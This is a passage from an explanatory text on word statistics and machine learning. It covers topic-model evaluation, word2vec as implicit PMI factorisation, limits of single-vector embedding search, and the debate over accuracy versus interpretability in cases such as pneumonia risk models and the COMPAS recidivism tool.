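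People usually describe a topic by its most probable words. In a model of *New York Times* articles, one topic's list included "computer", "technology", "system" and "internet", and another's included "film", "theater", "director" and "stage". Researchers often printed a few such lists to show that their topics made sense, but seldom tested this. Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) tested it in *Reading Tea Leaves* by turning the topics into puzzles for people to solve.

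They compared three models on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, using 50, 100 or 150 topics. The simplest, probabilistic latent semantic indexing, descends from LSA and fits a separate mixture of topics to each document. Latent Dirichlet allocation adds an assumption about how the mixtures vary between documents. The correlated topic model also allows for topics that tend to appear together, as politics and economics might.

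In the word puzzle, people saw the five most probable words from a topic and an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but common in another. They had to pick the intruder. For example, "apple" is easy to spot among "dog", "cat", "horse", "pig" and "cow". The intruder was also easy to spot in an art topic with the words "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting". But in a topic with the words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", seven out of eight people picked "taxis" instead of the intruder.

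A second puzzle tested whether the model had matched topics to articles sensibly. People read an article's title and first few sentences, then looked at four topics. Three were the most probable topics for that article, and people had to find the fourth.

Chang and colleagues then compared people's answers with the usual measure of a topic model, how well it predicts the words in articles it was not trained on. The correlated topic model usually predicted best. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, it gave the words that actually appeared an average rank of 852 out of a vocabulary of 15,273, compared with 930 for latent Dirichlet allocation. Yet people generally did worst with its topics on both puzzles. Across models and numbers of topics, better prediction tended to go with lower scores on the word puzzle. Chang and colleagues suggest that models with more topics may divide subjects too finely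 for people to find them useful.

The word puzzle may have been somewhat unfair to the correlated topic model. Chang and colleagues point out that the intruder could come from a closely related topic, which would make it harder to spot even if both topics made sense. The conflict was also weaker in the article puzzle. For the other two models, adding topics improved predictions and left people's scores nearly unchanged.

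How well people agreed with a model also depended on the article. They agreed closely with a 50-topic latent Dirichlet allocation model on Wikipedia's article about a clear and narrow subject, the dance called the Lindy Hop, but much less on the article "Book", which covers history, science and commerce.

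## How did word statistics lead from latent semantic analysis to large language models?

Latent semantic analysis (LSA) and topic models both start from counts of the words in each document. In 2013 researchers at Google released word2vec, a program that reads through a text and adjusts a list of numbers, called a vector, for each word until the vectors predict which words occur near one another. Word2vec doesn't build a table of word counts, but within about a year two researchers had shown that its method is closely related to factorising one. The larger change came in 2018, with language models that compute a new vector for a word each time it occurs.

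### Real neighbours and random words

*Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) describes the best-known version of word2vec. Every word has two vectors, one for when it is the current word and one for when it is a neighbour of another word. The obvious way to train them would be to calculate the probability of every possible neighbour for each word in the text. Those probabilities must add up to 1, so each step would involve the whole vocabulary, often 100,000 to 10 million words.

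Negative sampling replaces this with an easier task. For each real pair of neighbours, the program draws k random words, then adjusts the vectors to tell the real neighbour from the random ones. It tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$\log\sigma(v_w\cdot u_c)+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\sigma(-v_w\cdot u_{r_i})$$

Here v is the current word's vector, u_c is the real neighbour's vector, the u_r are the random words' vectors, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a number into a probability. This is logistic regression, except that training adjusts both vectors in each dot product.

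Suppose "coffee" has the vector (1.0, 0.5) and "cup", as a neighbour, has (0.4, 0.2). Their dot product is 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.62 that the pair is real. The pair is real, so the error is 1 − 0.62, or 0.38. The program multiplies each vector by the error and a step size, then adds the result to the other vector. With a step size of 1, much larger than is normal in practice, the vectors become (1.15, 0.58) and (0.78, 0.39), and the probability rises to 0.75. For a random word, the program subtracts instead. The calculation is almost the same as the one that fits film ratings, with words and neighbours in place of users and films.

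"Coffee" and "tea" end up with similar vectors even if the two words seldom appear together, because both must have high dot products with the vectors for "cup" and "drink".

Mikolov and colleagues found that 5 to 20 random words for each real one worked well on small collections of text, and 2 to 5 on large ones. They also skipped most occurrences of very common words, such as "the", because these occur near almost every other word. A word that made up 1% of the text was kept only about one time in 32. In one comparison, this cut training time from 97 minutes to 36 without reducing accuracy. The program could train on more than 100 billion words in a day on one machine.

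The vectors became famous for solving analogies. If you take the vector for "Madrid", subtract "Spain" and add "France", the closest word is "Paris". After training on a billion words of news, the best versions in that comparison answered 61% of such questions correctly, although no one had programmed in the concept of a capital. The scoring raised accuracy a little by excluding the three words in the question as possible answers.

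### One cell of the table

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what the dot products should be if training succeeds completely. Suppose a text has a million pairs of neighbouring words, with "coffee" as the current word in 2,000 of them and "cup" as the neighbour in 5,000. If the two words were unrelated, they would form a pair about 2,000 × 5,000 / 1,000,000 = 10 times. If they actually do so 200 times, the ratio is 20, and its natural logarithm, 3.00, is their pointwise mutual information (PMI).

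With five random words for each real one, the program also sees five million random pairs, and about 50 of these put "coffee" with "cup". It therefore meets the pair 250 times, and 200 of those are real. The best probability it can give is 0.8, or odds of 4, so the best dot product is the logarithm of 4, about 1.39. This equals the PMI of 3.00 minus the logarithm of 5, which is 1.61. In general, if n_wc is the count for the pair, n_w and n_c are the counts for the two words, and N is the number of real pairs,

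$$v_w\cdot u_c=\log\frac{n_{wc}\,N}{n_w\,n_c}-\log k$$

The same holds for every pair of words, so multiplying the table of word vectors by the table of neighbour vectors would reproduce a table of PMI values, each reduced by log k. The program factorises this table without building it. The entries are also closely related to naive Bayes weights, such as the 3.00 for "winner".

The result depends on conditions that real training doesn't meet. The vectors need enough dimensions for each dot product to reach its best value independently of the others. *InfiniteWalk* (2020) states this assumption as at least one dimension per word, but Mikolov and colleagues used 300 dimensions for 692,000 words. The formula also assumes that the program draws random words in proportion to their frequency, which word2vec does only approximately. If two words never occur together, the formula includes the logarithm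 of zero, which no finite vectors can match. The trained vectors therefore only approximate the formula, and the proof does not determine which approximation training produces.

One way to choose a compromise is to build the table and apply a singular value decomposition (SVD). Levy and Goldberg found that the resulting vectors were at least as good as word2vec's for judging whether two words have similar meanings, but worse for analogies. They suspected the difference arose because word2vec trains on common pairs more often and so fits them more closely, while SVD gives every cell equal weight.

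### Counting against predicting

In *Don't count, predict!*, Baroni, Dinu and Kruszewski (2014) compared methods that count neighbouring words with methods that learn to predict them. The predictive methods performed much better across a wide range of tasks about word meaning.

A year later, Levy, Goldberg and Ido Dagan argued that much of this advantage came from settings that people could also use with counts. *IMAGINATOR* (2023) summarises their view as crediting design choices and tuning rather than the prediction algorithm. For example, when word2vec draws its random words, it raises each word's frequency to the power of 0.75, so a word 10,000 times rarer than another comes up only 1,000 times less often. Making the same adjustment when calculating PMI corrects a bias that otherwise gives rare words very high values.

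Comparisons of neural recommenders later had a similar problem. Better settings did not close the whole gap between word2vec and SVD, as ordinary SVD of a PMI table still did much worse on analogies. The reason became clearer only in 2025.

### One factor at a time

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, studied a simplified word2vec. They gave each word one vector instead of two, replaced the training objective with an approximation that is accurate for small dot products, and weighted the pairs so that all of them counted equally. With these changes, training becomes an ordinary least-squares factorisation of a different table:

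$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

P_ij is how often words i and j occur together, as a share of all pairs, and P_iP_j is the share expected if they were unrelated. The entry for "coffee" and "cup" is (200 − 10)/(½ × 210), about 1.81. Two words that never occur together get −2, whereas their PMI would be minus infinity. This matters because an SVD of the PMI table mostly fits pairs that rarely or never occur. With the new table, Eckart and Young's theorem gives the best vectors if the factors kept are not negative.

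Karkada and colleagues also worked out the order in which training finds the factors. If the vectors start out very small, each factor stays near zero for a while, grows quickly, then levels off. A factor with strength λ in the table, starting from a strength of s², takes a time of about

$$t=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\lambda}{s^2}$$

If two factors have strengths of 4 and 1 and both start from 0.0001, the learning times are about 2.6 and 9.2, so the program learns the first before the second has grown noticeably. Stopping early therefore has much the same effect as keeping fewer factors. Simon Funk designed his Netflix program to work this way, but here it happens on its own. The argument for random starting values is not yet a complete proof, though experiments matched it well.

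The researchers trained several kinds of 200-dimensional vectors on two billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The last column of the table shows how well the vectors agree with people's ratings of how related two words are.

| Method | Analogies correct (%) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0 | 0.698 |
| Simplified word2vec | 65.1 | 0.682 |
| SVD of the new table | 66.3 | 0.683 |
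| SVD of PMI, with negative values set to zero | 50.6 | 0.690 |
| SVD of PMI | 8.4 | 0.221 |

In one test, a program that counted words and applied singular value decomposition (SVD) to the resulting table scored within two points of word2vec on analogies, as long as the table's cells contained the right quantity. So for word vectors of this kind, it matters little whether a program counts or predicts. But the test was small by present standards and left out other popular methods of making word vectors.

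People can label word2vec's leading factors. The words closest to the first factor are names such as "Jones" and "Scott", which are common in biographies. The second factor is about government and the third is about geography. Later factors are as hard to label as LSA's. For example, the words closest to the hundredth include "il", "northern", "di" and "worker".

### A new vector for every occurrence

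Word2vec has the same difficulty with "bank" as LSA, since one vector has to cover both the river and the money meanings. It also has trouble with phrases whose meaning is not a combination of their words' meanings, and Mikolov and colleagues give the example of "Boston Globe", a newspaper. They looked for words that occur side by side unusually often and treated them as one word. They scored each pair by dividing its count by the product of the two words' counts, which is the same ratio as in PMI, apart from a small correction for rare phrases. Merging words works for names, but it cannot separate the meanings of "bank", because only the rest of the sentence shows which one the writer intended.

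Three models from 2018 compute each word's vector from its context. ELMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, processes a sentence in both directions with a recurrent neural network, which takes one word at a time. OpenAI's GPT predicts each word from the words before it. Google's BERT predicts hidden words from the words on both sides. GPT and BERT are transformers, which use a step called attention to combine information from other words into each word's vector.

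Two-number vectors can illustrate attention. Let the first number stand for money and the second for water, and let "bank" be (1, 1), "river" (0, 2) and "loan" (2, 0). To update "bank" in the phrase "river bank", the model takes the dot product of "bank" with itself and with "river". Both dot products are 2, so the two words get equal weight, and the new vector for "bank" is their average, (0.5, 1.5). In "bank loan", the same calculation gives (1.5, 0.5), so "bank" has a different vector in each phrase.

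A real transformer first multiplies the vectors by tables of learned parameters. It runs many such attention steps side by side, adds the results to the original vectors, and applies a non-linear step. Each layer repeats these steps. The first GPT had 12 layers and the larger BERT had 24. The model receives information about each word's position, so it can distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", which have identical word counts.

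Large language models still use some of the older method. They learn from which words people use together, and GPT's last step is to take the dot product of a vector for the text so far with a vector for each possible next word. In principle, these dot products could fill a table with a row for every possible text and a column for every word. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analyses a simplified model of next-word prediction and relates the concepts the model learns to principal components of the statistics of its training text.

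Nobody could write out such a table for a real language model. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^47 possible ten-word texts, almost none of which have ever occurred. Factorisation can't give a useful vector for a row with no data, such as the row for a new film in a recommender. Nearly every sentence gives a language model a new row, and its layers have to compute a vector for it from the words. The attention weights also change from one sentence to the next. Karkada and colleagues can calculate the factors of their simplified word2vec from word counts alone, but no known table of counts gives the vector that a model like GPT will compute for a new sentence.

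### Search with one vector per document

Developers also applied language models to LSA's original task. In embedding search, a model turns the query and each document into a single vector each, usually of several hundred to a few thousand numbers. The search engine then ranks the documents by cosine similarity to the query, as LSA does. The model can use the whole sentence to interpret "bank", but it still has to fit everything in a document into one vector.

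A short vector limits which sets of documents a search can return. Place four documents on a circle, at north, east, south and west. A query is a direction, and the two documents closest to it are always next to each other, so no query can return only north and south. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a general limit. Suppose that for every set of k documents out of n, some query scores all of them higher than every other document, by at least 2γ. Then the number of dimensions d must satisfy

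$$d\ \ge\ \frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

The proof is a packing argument. Each set needs its own query vector, and any two of these vectors must be at least 2γ apart because they rank some pair of documents in opposite orders. Balls of radius γ around them therefore don't overlap, and at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of these balls fit in the available space.

For a million documents and γ of 0.1, the formula gives a minimum of 12 dimensions for returning every possible pair of documents and 3,296 for every possible set of 1,000. Large web search systems generally use fewer than 1,000 dimensions. As the sets grow, any fixed number of dimensions becomes too small to return every combination, although people may never want most of them.

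Weller and colleagues also built a simple test called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short profiles of invented people, each listing things the person likes, and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes quokkas?" Each question has two matching profiles, and these pairs cover nearly every possible pairing in a group of 46 people. According to *Retrieval Faces Hard Limits*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the embedding model Promptriever ranked the right profiles in its top 100 results only 19% of the time, and Google's Gemini Embeddings did so about 10% of the time. BM25, a standard word-matching formula that gives more weight to rarer words, was nearly perfect.

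BM25 has an advantage here because "quokkas" appears in both the question and the answer. When the researchers replaced the items in a 46-profile version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, and it did worse than most of the embedding models. The score of one embedding model, Qwen3, fell by 39%. Word matching in effect uses a vector with one dimension for every word, which preserves exact terms. Embedding search, like LSA, loses some of that precision but can find texts with different wording.

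### Is dimension really the problem?

The theorem doesn't explain the low scores on LIMIT. For pairs from 50,000 documents, with γ still at 0.1, it requires only nine dimensions, and the models had between 1,024 and 4,096. Nine is only a minimum, so more might be necessary, but S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* that five dimensions are enough if the scores can be very close together.

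Their argument starts by numbering the documents along a line. If documents 2 and 4 out of five are relevant, the polynomial

$$-(x-1.5)(x-2.5)(x-3.5)(x-4.5)$$

is positive at 2 and 4 and negative at 1, 3 and 5. Multiplied out, it has five coefficients, and these form the query's vector. Document x has the vector (1, x, x², x³, x⁴), so the dot product of the two is the value of the polynomial. Two relevant documents never need a polynomial with more than five coefficients, however many documents there are. With 50,000 documents, though, the scores would be so sensitive to tiny errors that nobody could use this in practice.

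Other results suggest that practical embeddings don't need many dimensions either. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) proved that if each query has a fixed number of relevant documents, the dimension needed for nearly the widest possible gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant documents grows only with the logarithm of the number of documents. Going from a million documents to a billion would raise it by about half. In one experiment, Weller and colleagues had adjusted the vectors directly to fit the answers, and their results suggested that 1,024 dimensions could handle all pairs from only about 4 million documents. Bangachev and colleagues succeeded with far fewer dimensions by using a different training objective, so that estimate partly reflects the training method.

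A second explanation is that the models had never seen documents like these. Weller and colleagues rejected it because training on similar examples raised the share of right answers ranked in the top ten only to 2.8%. S and colleagues trained a different model on some of LIMIT's own questions, tested it on the rest, and raised the figure from about 1% to 40%. But all the answers come from the same 46 profiles. A model that learned to put those 46 first, in random order, would score 22%, so perhaps half of the improvement has little to do with understanding the questions. The training also reduced the share of right answers ranked in the model's top 100 on ordinary web search questions from 63% to 38%.

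In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept the document vectors fixed and used the known answers to calculate the best possible vector for each query. These vectors could find at least 95% of the relevant documents in nearly all of 20 collections, but the vectors that models produced for the same queries rarely found more than 50%. After training on LIMIT's questions, one model got all of those right but only 6.8% of new ones, hardly better than picking two of the 46 profiles at random.

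This is good evidence that the vectors have enough dimensions for these collections. It is weaker evidence that a better model could reach 95%, because with hundreds of adjustable numbers and only a few relevant documents, it is easy to find a vector that fits answers you already know. Wikum and colleagues also constructed an artificial task in which a small network could produce perfect query vectors, but a broad class of training methods would need an impractical number of steps to find that network. They don't claim that real searches resemble this task.

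Keeping a separate vector for each word in a document avoids much of the difficulty. The search engine matches each word of the query with the most similar word in the document and adds up the similarities. After training, a model of this kind found 99.8% of the answers to new LIMIT questions. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) proves that for some ranking tasks the length of a single vector would have to grow exponentially, while several vectors per document could stay reasonably small. But storing and comparing many vectors for each document takes more memory and computation.

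LIMIT is an unusual test, and embeddings can do far better than word matching on other tests. *ExecRetrieval* (2026) tested searches for computer code that works when run. BM25 had a working program in its top ten for 42% of 939 queries, while the weakest embedding model did so for 67% and the best for all of them. But even the best ranked a working program first only 33% of the time. Most of LSA's errors in Dumais's large trial were also near misses.

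VentureBeat's *New DeepMind study reveals a hidden bottleneck in vector search* reports that Weller and colleagues recommend combining embeddings with other search methods. Many systems already use a fast search to find candidates, then have a slower model read each one together with the query. When the researchers gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 profiles and 1,000 questions at once, it answered every question correctly. The best embedding model found fewer than 60% of the answers in its top two results. Reading every document this way would be too slow for a large collection, so the fast search still determines which documents the slower model sees.

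## Does higher accuracy require a less interpretable model?

Face recognition and text search both became more accurate as the models behind them became harder to understand. Researchers disagree about whether higher accuracy requires models that are harder to understand. Much of the disagreement comes from treating "simple" and "interpretable" as the same thing. A model with hundreds of parts isn't simple, but it is interpretable if a person can name and follow those parts.

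### Trees and forests

The statistician Leo Breiman believed that accuracy and interpretability usually conflict. As a consultant, he had often used decision trees, which sort cases using a series of yes–no questions. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) describes one he used to analyse delays in Colorado's criminal courts. One of its questions singled out a district as slow, and after he showed the tree to the state's judges, he heard one say he had known all along that they were dragging their feet there. Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction.

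His own remedy was the random forest, which grows perhaps 100 trees on the same data. Each question in a tree is chosen from only a few randomly selected features, so that the trees differ. The trees then vote, and their different mistakes partly cancel out, as with blending in the Netflix Prize. If three trees were each right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 78% of the time. Real trees share many of their errors, so each extra tree improves accuracy by less than this.

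The table gives the percentage of errors on some of Breiman's test problems.

| Data | Single tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Types of glass | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Printed letters | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1 | 6.2 |

Breiman gave random forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, because hardly anyone could work out why 100 trees had voted as they did. He concluded that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors", and advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand the result.

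The table is good evidence that a forest beats one tree built in the usual way, but weaker evidence about interpretable models in general. The usual program picks the best question at each step without looking ahead, so a better tree of the same size may exist. The share of the single tree's errors that the forest avoids also ranges from about one in 25 on the diabetes data to nearly three in four on the letters.

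### Many models that fit equally well

Breiman also observed that many different models can fit the same data about equally well, a point his critics would later use against him. Suppose a researcher has 30 features and wants an equation that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 sets of five to choose from, and usually many of the resulting equations have errors within 1% of the lowest. Each implies a different answer about which features matter. Breiman found the same thing when he trained a small neural network 100 times from different starting values and got 32 different solutions with about the same test error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of one incident. He saw it as a warning to statisticians who fitted one equation and took it as a description of how nature works.

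In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that accuracy and interpretability do not generally conflict, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages, blood pressures or previous convictions. If many models predict such data about equally well, there is a fair chance that one of them is interpretable. She therefore wants people who make serious decisions about health or prison to look for an interpretable model before settling for an opaque one with a separate explanation. An explanation that sometimes disagrees with the opaque model will sometimes mislead people, and if it always agreed, it could replace the model.

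In symbols, if L(f) is the error of a model f, the set of good models is

$$\{f : L(f)\le L_{\text{best}}+\varepsilon\}$$

where ε is the extra error that people are willing to accept. Suppose a hospital score adds up two symptoms, and the most accurate weights for them are 2.3 and 0.8. If the error stays within ε as long as each weight is within 0.5 of its best value, the whole numbers 2 and 1 will do, and a nurse can add them up without a computer. This works wherever the best weights lie, because every number is within 0.5 of a whole number. If the error became too large as soon as a weight moved by 0.1, no pair of whole numbers would be good enough.

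So it matters whether any of the good models are interpretable, as well as how many there are. Rotating the factors in a 100-factor recommender produces infinitely many equivalent versions, but there may be none whose factors anyone could name. The argument that a large set of good models is likely to include an interpretable one works best when the outcome depends heavily on chance or on things nobody measured, because then the finer details of a model make little difference to its error. It also requires features that mean something to people, and a way to find the interpretable model among an enormous number of others.

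That last condition has become easier to meet. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) acknowledges that Breiman worked without modern computers. She also suggests that by "simple" models he meant only linear models and unoptimised trees.

### Pneumonia and asthma

In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. About 11% of the patients had died. The researchers used each model to select the patients most likely to survive, then counted how many of those had died.

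In the 1997 comparison, the models performed almost equally well, although people often cite this project as a case in which a neural network won. Whether the models selected 10% of the patients or 60%, the death rates among those selected were within one percentage point of one another. When each model selected about 30%, fewer than 1.5% of those patients had died. The neural network had about 600 parameters, while one version of logistic regression had ten and needed only nine facts about each patient. The researchers estimated that it would take between 27,000 and 2.6 million cases to show reliably that any of the other models differed from their main logistic regression.

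One of the eight was a program that learned rules. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, give as an example the rule that a patient under 23 with enough oxygen in the blood is at low risk. They wanted a model simple enough for a doctor to use with pencil and paper, but the program's rule sets in the 1997 comparison were too large for that, with between 90 and 427 rules. A doctor could read any single rule but could not easily work out what all of them together would predict.

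The rule learner also showed that accuracy alone can be a poor guide to usefulness. When both kinds of mistake counted equally, its rules classified 89.9% of the test patients correctly, but they labelled almost everyone low risk, including 422 people who died. When labelling a dying patient low risk counted as 30 times worse than the opposite mistake, accuracy fell to 44.6%. These rules put only 35% of patients in the low-risk group, and 15 of those 1,521 people died, or about 1%. The doctors on the project considered that rate acceptable, which made these rules more useful despite their lower accuracy.

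On one of the project's data sets, the program learned to predict a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A program that used the pattern to send people with asthma home would deny them the care that had protected them.

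Test data could not have exposed this mistake, because the test patients with asthma had received the same intensive care, so a model scored better if it rated them as low risk. Someone with medical knowledge had to read the rule to recognize that it was wrong.

The neural networks had presumably learned the same asthma pattern. The researchers could correct it in several ways, such as retraining the networks without the asthma patients. They were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had found. For instance, pregnant women might also have received unusually thorough treatment, and a network might then recommend sending them home. The team decided to use only models it could understand, such as logistic regression. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could correct it by changing one weight.

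Caruana and his colleagues use AUC to compare the accuracy of logistic regression and the neural network. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The researchers put the neural network's lead at about 0.02 on the data from 78 hospitals. On another data set the lead was much larger, with the neural network scoring 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77.

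The larger gap is misleading. It comes from *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), in which Cooper, Abraham and colleagues trained 11 models on 1,601 patients to predict death, severe complications or certain admissions to intensive care. Logistic regression scored 0.83 when trained on 1,200 patients but only 0.77 when trained on all 1,601, perhaps because of how it selected features. Naive Bayes scored 0.854 and the learned rules 0.851, neither significantly worse than the best network's 0.863.

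The test could easily have missed a real difference, though, because only 79 of the 686 test patients had bad outcomes. Cooper and colleagues argued that even small gains matter for such a common and expensive illness. At one setting, their network would have admitted 43% of the test patients, where doctors had admitted 59%, and about the same proportion of those sent home would have become seriously ill. This estimate assumes that patients who did well in hospital would have done equally well at home, which is false for patients with asthma.

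### Curves that doctors can edit

Two decades later, Caruana and his colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a generalised additive model. Logistic regression gives each feature a single weight, so every extra year of age has to change the score by the same amount. An additive model gives each feature a curve instead, and it can also include a few terms for pairs of features:

$$\text{score}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

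The logistic function converts the score into a probability, as it does for a naive Bayes filter. The average patient has a score of about −2.2, or a 10% risk of death. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5 °C adds at least 1. A patient with both who is otherwise average has a score of at least about −0.85, or a risk of at least about 30%. A doctor can look at each curve as a graph and each pair as a coloured map.

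The table gives the AUC on the pneumonia data and on a newer task, predicting which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Boosted trees are another way of combining many trees, in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

| Model | Pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
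| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive models matched or beat the opaque ones on both tasks. The table doesn't include a neural network, but *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract about the same work, reports that the new model was as accurate as the best networks from the 1990s. The extra flexibility of the curves seems to matter, because the AUC fell by about 0.01 when the researchers replaced the measurements with ranges that medical experts had chosen, such as ages 40 to 54.

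Like the old models, the new one predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Nobody had noticed these two patterns in the 1990s, and they may have the same cause as the asthma pattern. A doctor can delete such a term from the model or redraw its graph. The graph for heart rate had an odd flat stretch because no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, as the hospitals' database had entered every normal rate as zero.

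Doctors noticed these problems because the curves contradicted something they knew. They would be less likely to question a false pattern that sounded plausible. For example, the model's predicted risk rises suddenly at ages 67 and 86, and Caruana and his colleagues could not tell whether this reflected retirement, a change in treatment or an accident of the data. They warn against reading the curves as causes. Each curve, like a weight in logistic regression, depends on the model's other features, so if they removed asthma and retrained the model, the effect of asthma care could appear in another feature's curve.

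The model for hospital readmission has more than 4,000 terms, but only a few dozen may matter much for any one patient, and the program can rank them. One patient's high risk came mainly from 40 earlier hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year. In Lipton's terms the model is decomposable, though nobody could work through all of it by hand.

### Predicting who will be arrested again

American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, COMPAS uses 137 questions, including whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail, to produce a score from 1 to 10. The company that owns COMPAS keeps the formula secret.

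*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) found that a linear formula with only two features, age and number of previous convictions, predicted recidivism about as well as COMPAS for defendants from Broward County, Florida. The formula was about 67% accurate and COMPAS about 65%. People recruited online, with little or no experience of criminal justice, read short descriptions of the same defendants and were individually about 62% accurate.

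*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar result from a list of three rules. The list predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The rules were right 66.5% of the time, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. The paper also reports that its rule lists were as accurate as random forests.

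Their program, CORELS, avoids the weakness of ordinary tree-building by searching for the best possible list. It minimises

$$\frac{\text{number of wrong predictions}}{\text{number of people}}+\lambda K$$

where K is the number of rules and λ is a penalty for each one. There are far too many lists to try them all, but the program can rule out most without trying them. Suppose the best list so far scores 0.34. Another list begins with two rules that already get 33% of people wrong, and the penalty for two rules is 0.02. Later rules cannot undo those mistakes, so every list that begins this way will score at least 0.35, and the program can discard them all. It usually finds the best list within seconds and proves that it is the best in about ten minutes. The proof covers only the training data and lists built from a fixed set of candidate conditions, so a different kind of model could still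 do better.

The company that sells COMPAS disputed the comparison with 137 features, saying that the risk score uses only six inputs and that most of the questions concern a defendant's needs, such as treatment. If so, the two-feature formula replaced a score that was already fairly simple. *Psychological AI* points out that outsiders cannot tell whether COMPAS is an ordinary linear formula or something more complicated. Defendants cannot check their scores either, but if the formula has only six inputs, publishing it would solve that problem.

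A second dispute concerns the human predictions. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and again found little difference. People were right 64% of the time, COMPAS 65% and logistic regression 68%. People did worse than the formulas on three other sets of cases, especially when they weren't told after each guess whether they were right. In one of these sets, only 11% of defendants were arrested again for a violent crime. COMPAS and logistic regression were both right 89% of the time, the same as if they had predicted that nobody would be arrested, while people without feedback were right 60% of the time.

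Lin and colleagues compared how well each method ranked people by risk. In one dataset, with 15 facts about each person, the half that logistic regression ranked as riskiest included 80% of those who went back to prison. The figure was 74% for a checklist already in use and 58% for human judgement. These results favour formulas over unaided judgement, and the best formula in the test, logistic regression, is one that people can read.

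Recidivism is a favourable case for Rudin's argument. About 48% of the Broward County defendants were arrested again, so always predicting "no" would be right 52% of the time, and every method reached only the mid to high 60s. Much of what decides whether someone is arrested again happens after the prediction, so it is not in the table for any model to use.

The Rashomon effect also limits what people can learn from an interpretable model. People can see how much weight a formula gives to previous convictions, but an equally accurate formula may give them a different weight. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* used 350 logistic regressions, all nearly optimal on the Broward County data, to study how much race and five other features matter.

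### Tables of data since 2025

Opaque models have recently improved at prediction from tables too. In 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues published a new version of TabPFN, a transformer trained on millions of artificial tables. It takes in a whole table, including the known answers, and predicts the missing ones without further fitting. For classification on tables of up to 10,000 rows, it did better in about three seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning.

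TabArena, a benchmark from the same year, compared 16 kinds of model on 51 tables. Models like TabPFN did best on the smaller tables, and boosted trees still performed strongly overall. The explainable boosting machine, a descendant of Caruana's additive models, ranked below the top models.

Another 2025 study, by Sven Kruschel and colleagues, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The two results are compatible because a ranking depends mostly on how often one model beats another, so a model that loses narrowly on every dataset can rank far down. In the pneumonia table above, the gap between first and last place is 0.015.

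For tabular data, the most accurate model is now often an opaque one, but an interpretable model is frequently almost as accurate. Whether the extra accuracy is worth the loss of interpretability depends on the use. An online shop may want even a fraction of a percent more accuracy, while a hospital may prefer a model in which it can find misleading rules like the one about asthma. Simple methods have also performed well against neural networks in public tests of recommender systems, though these simple methods are not always interpretable.

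### Predicting the effects of genes

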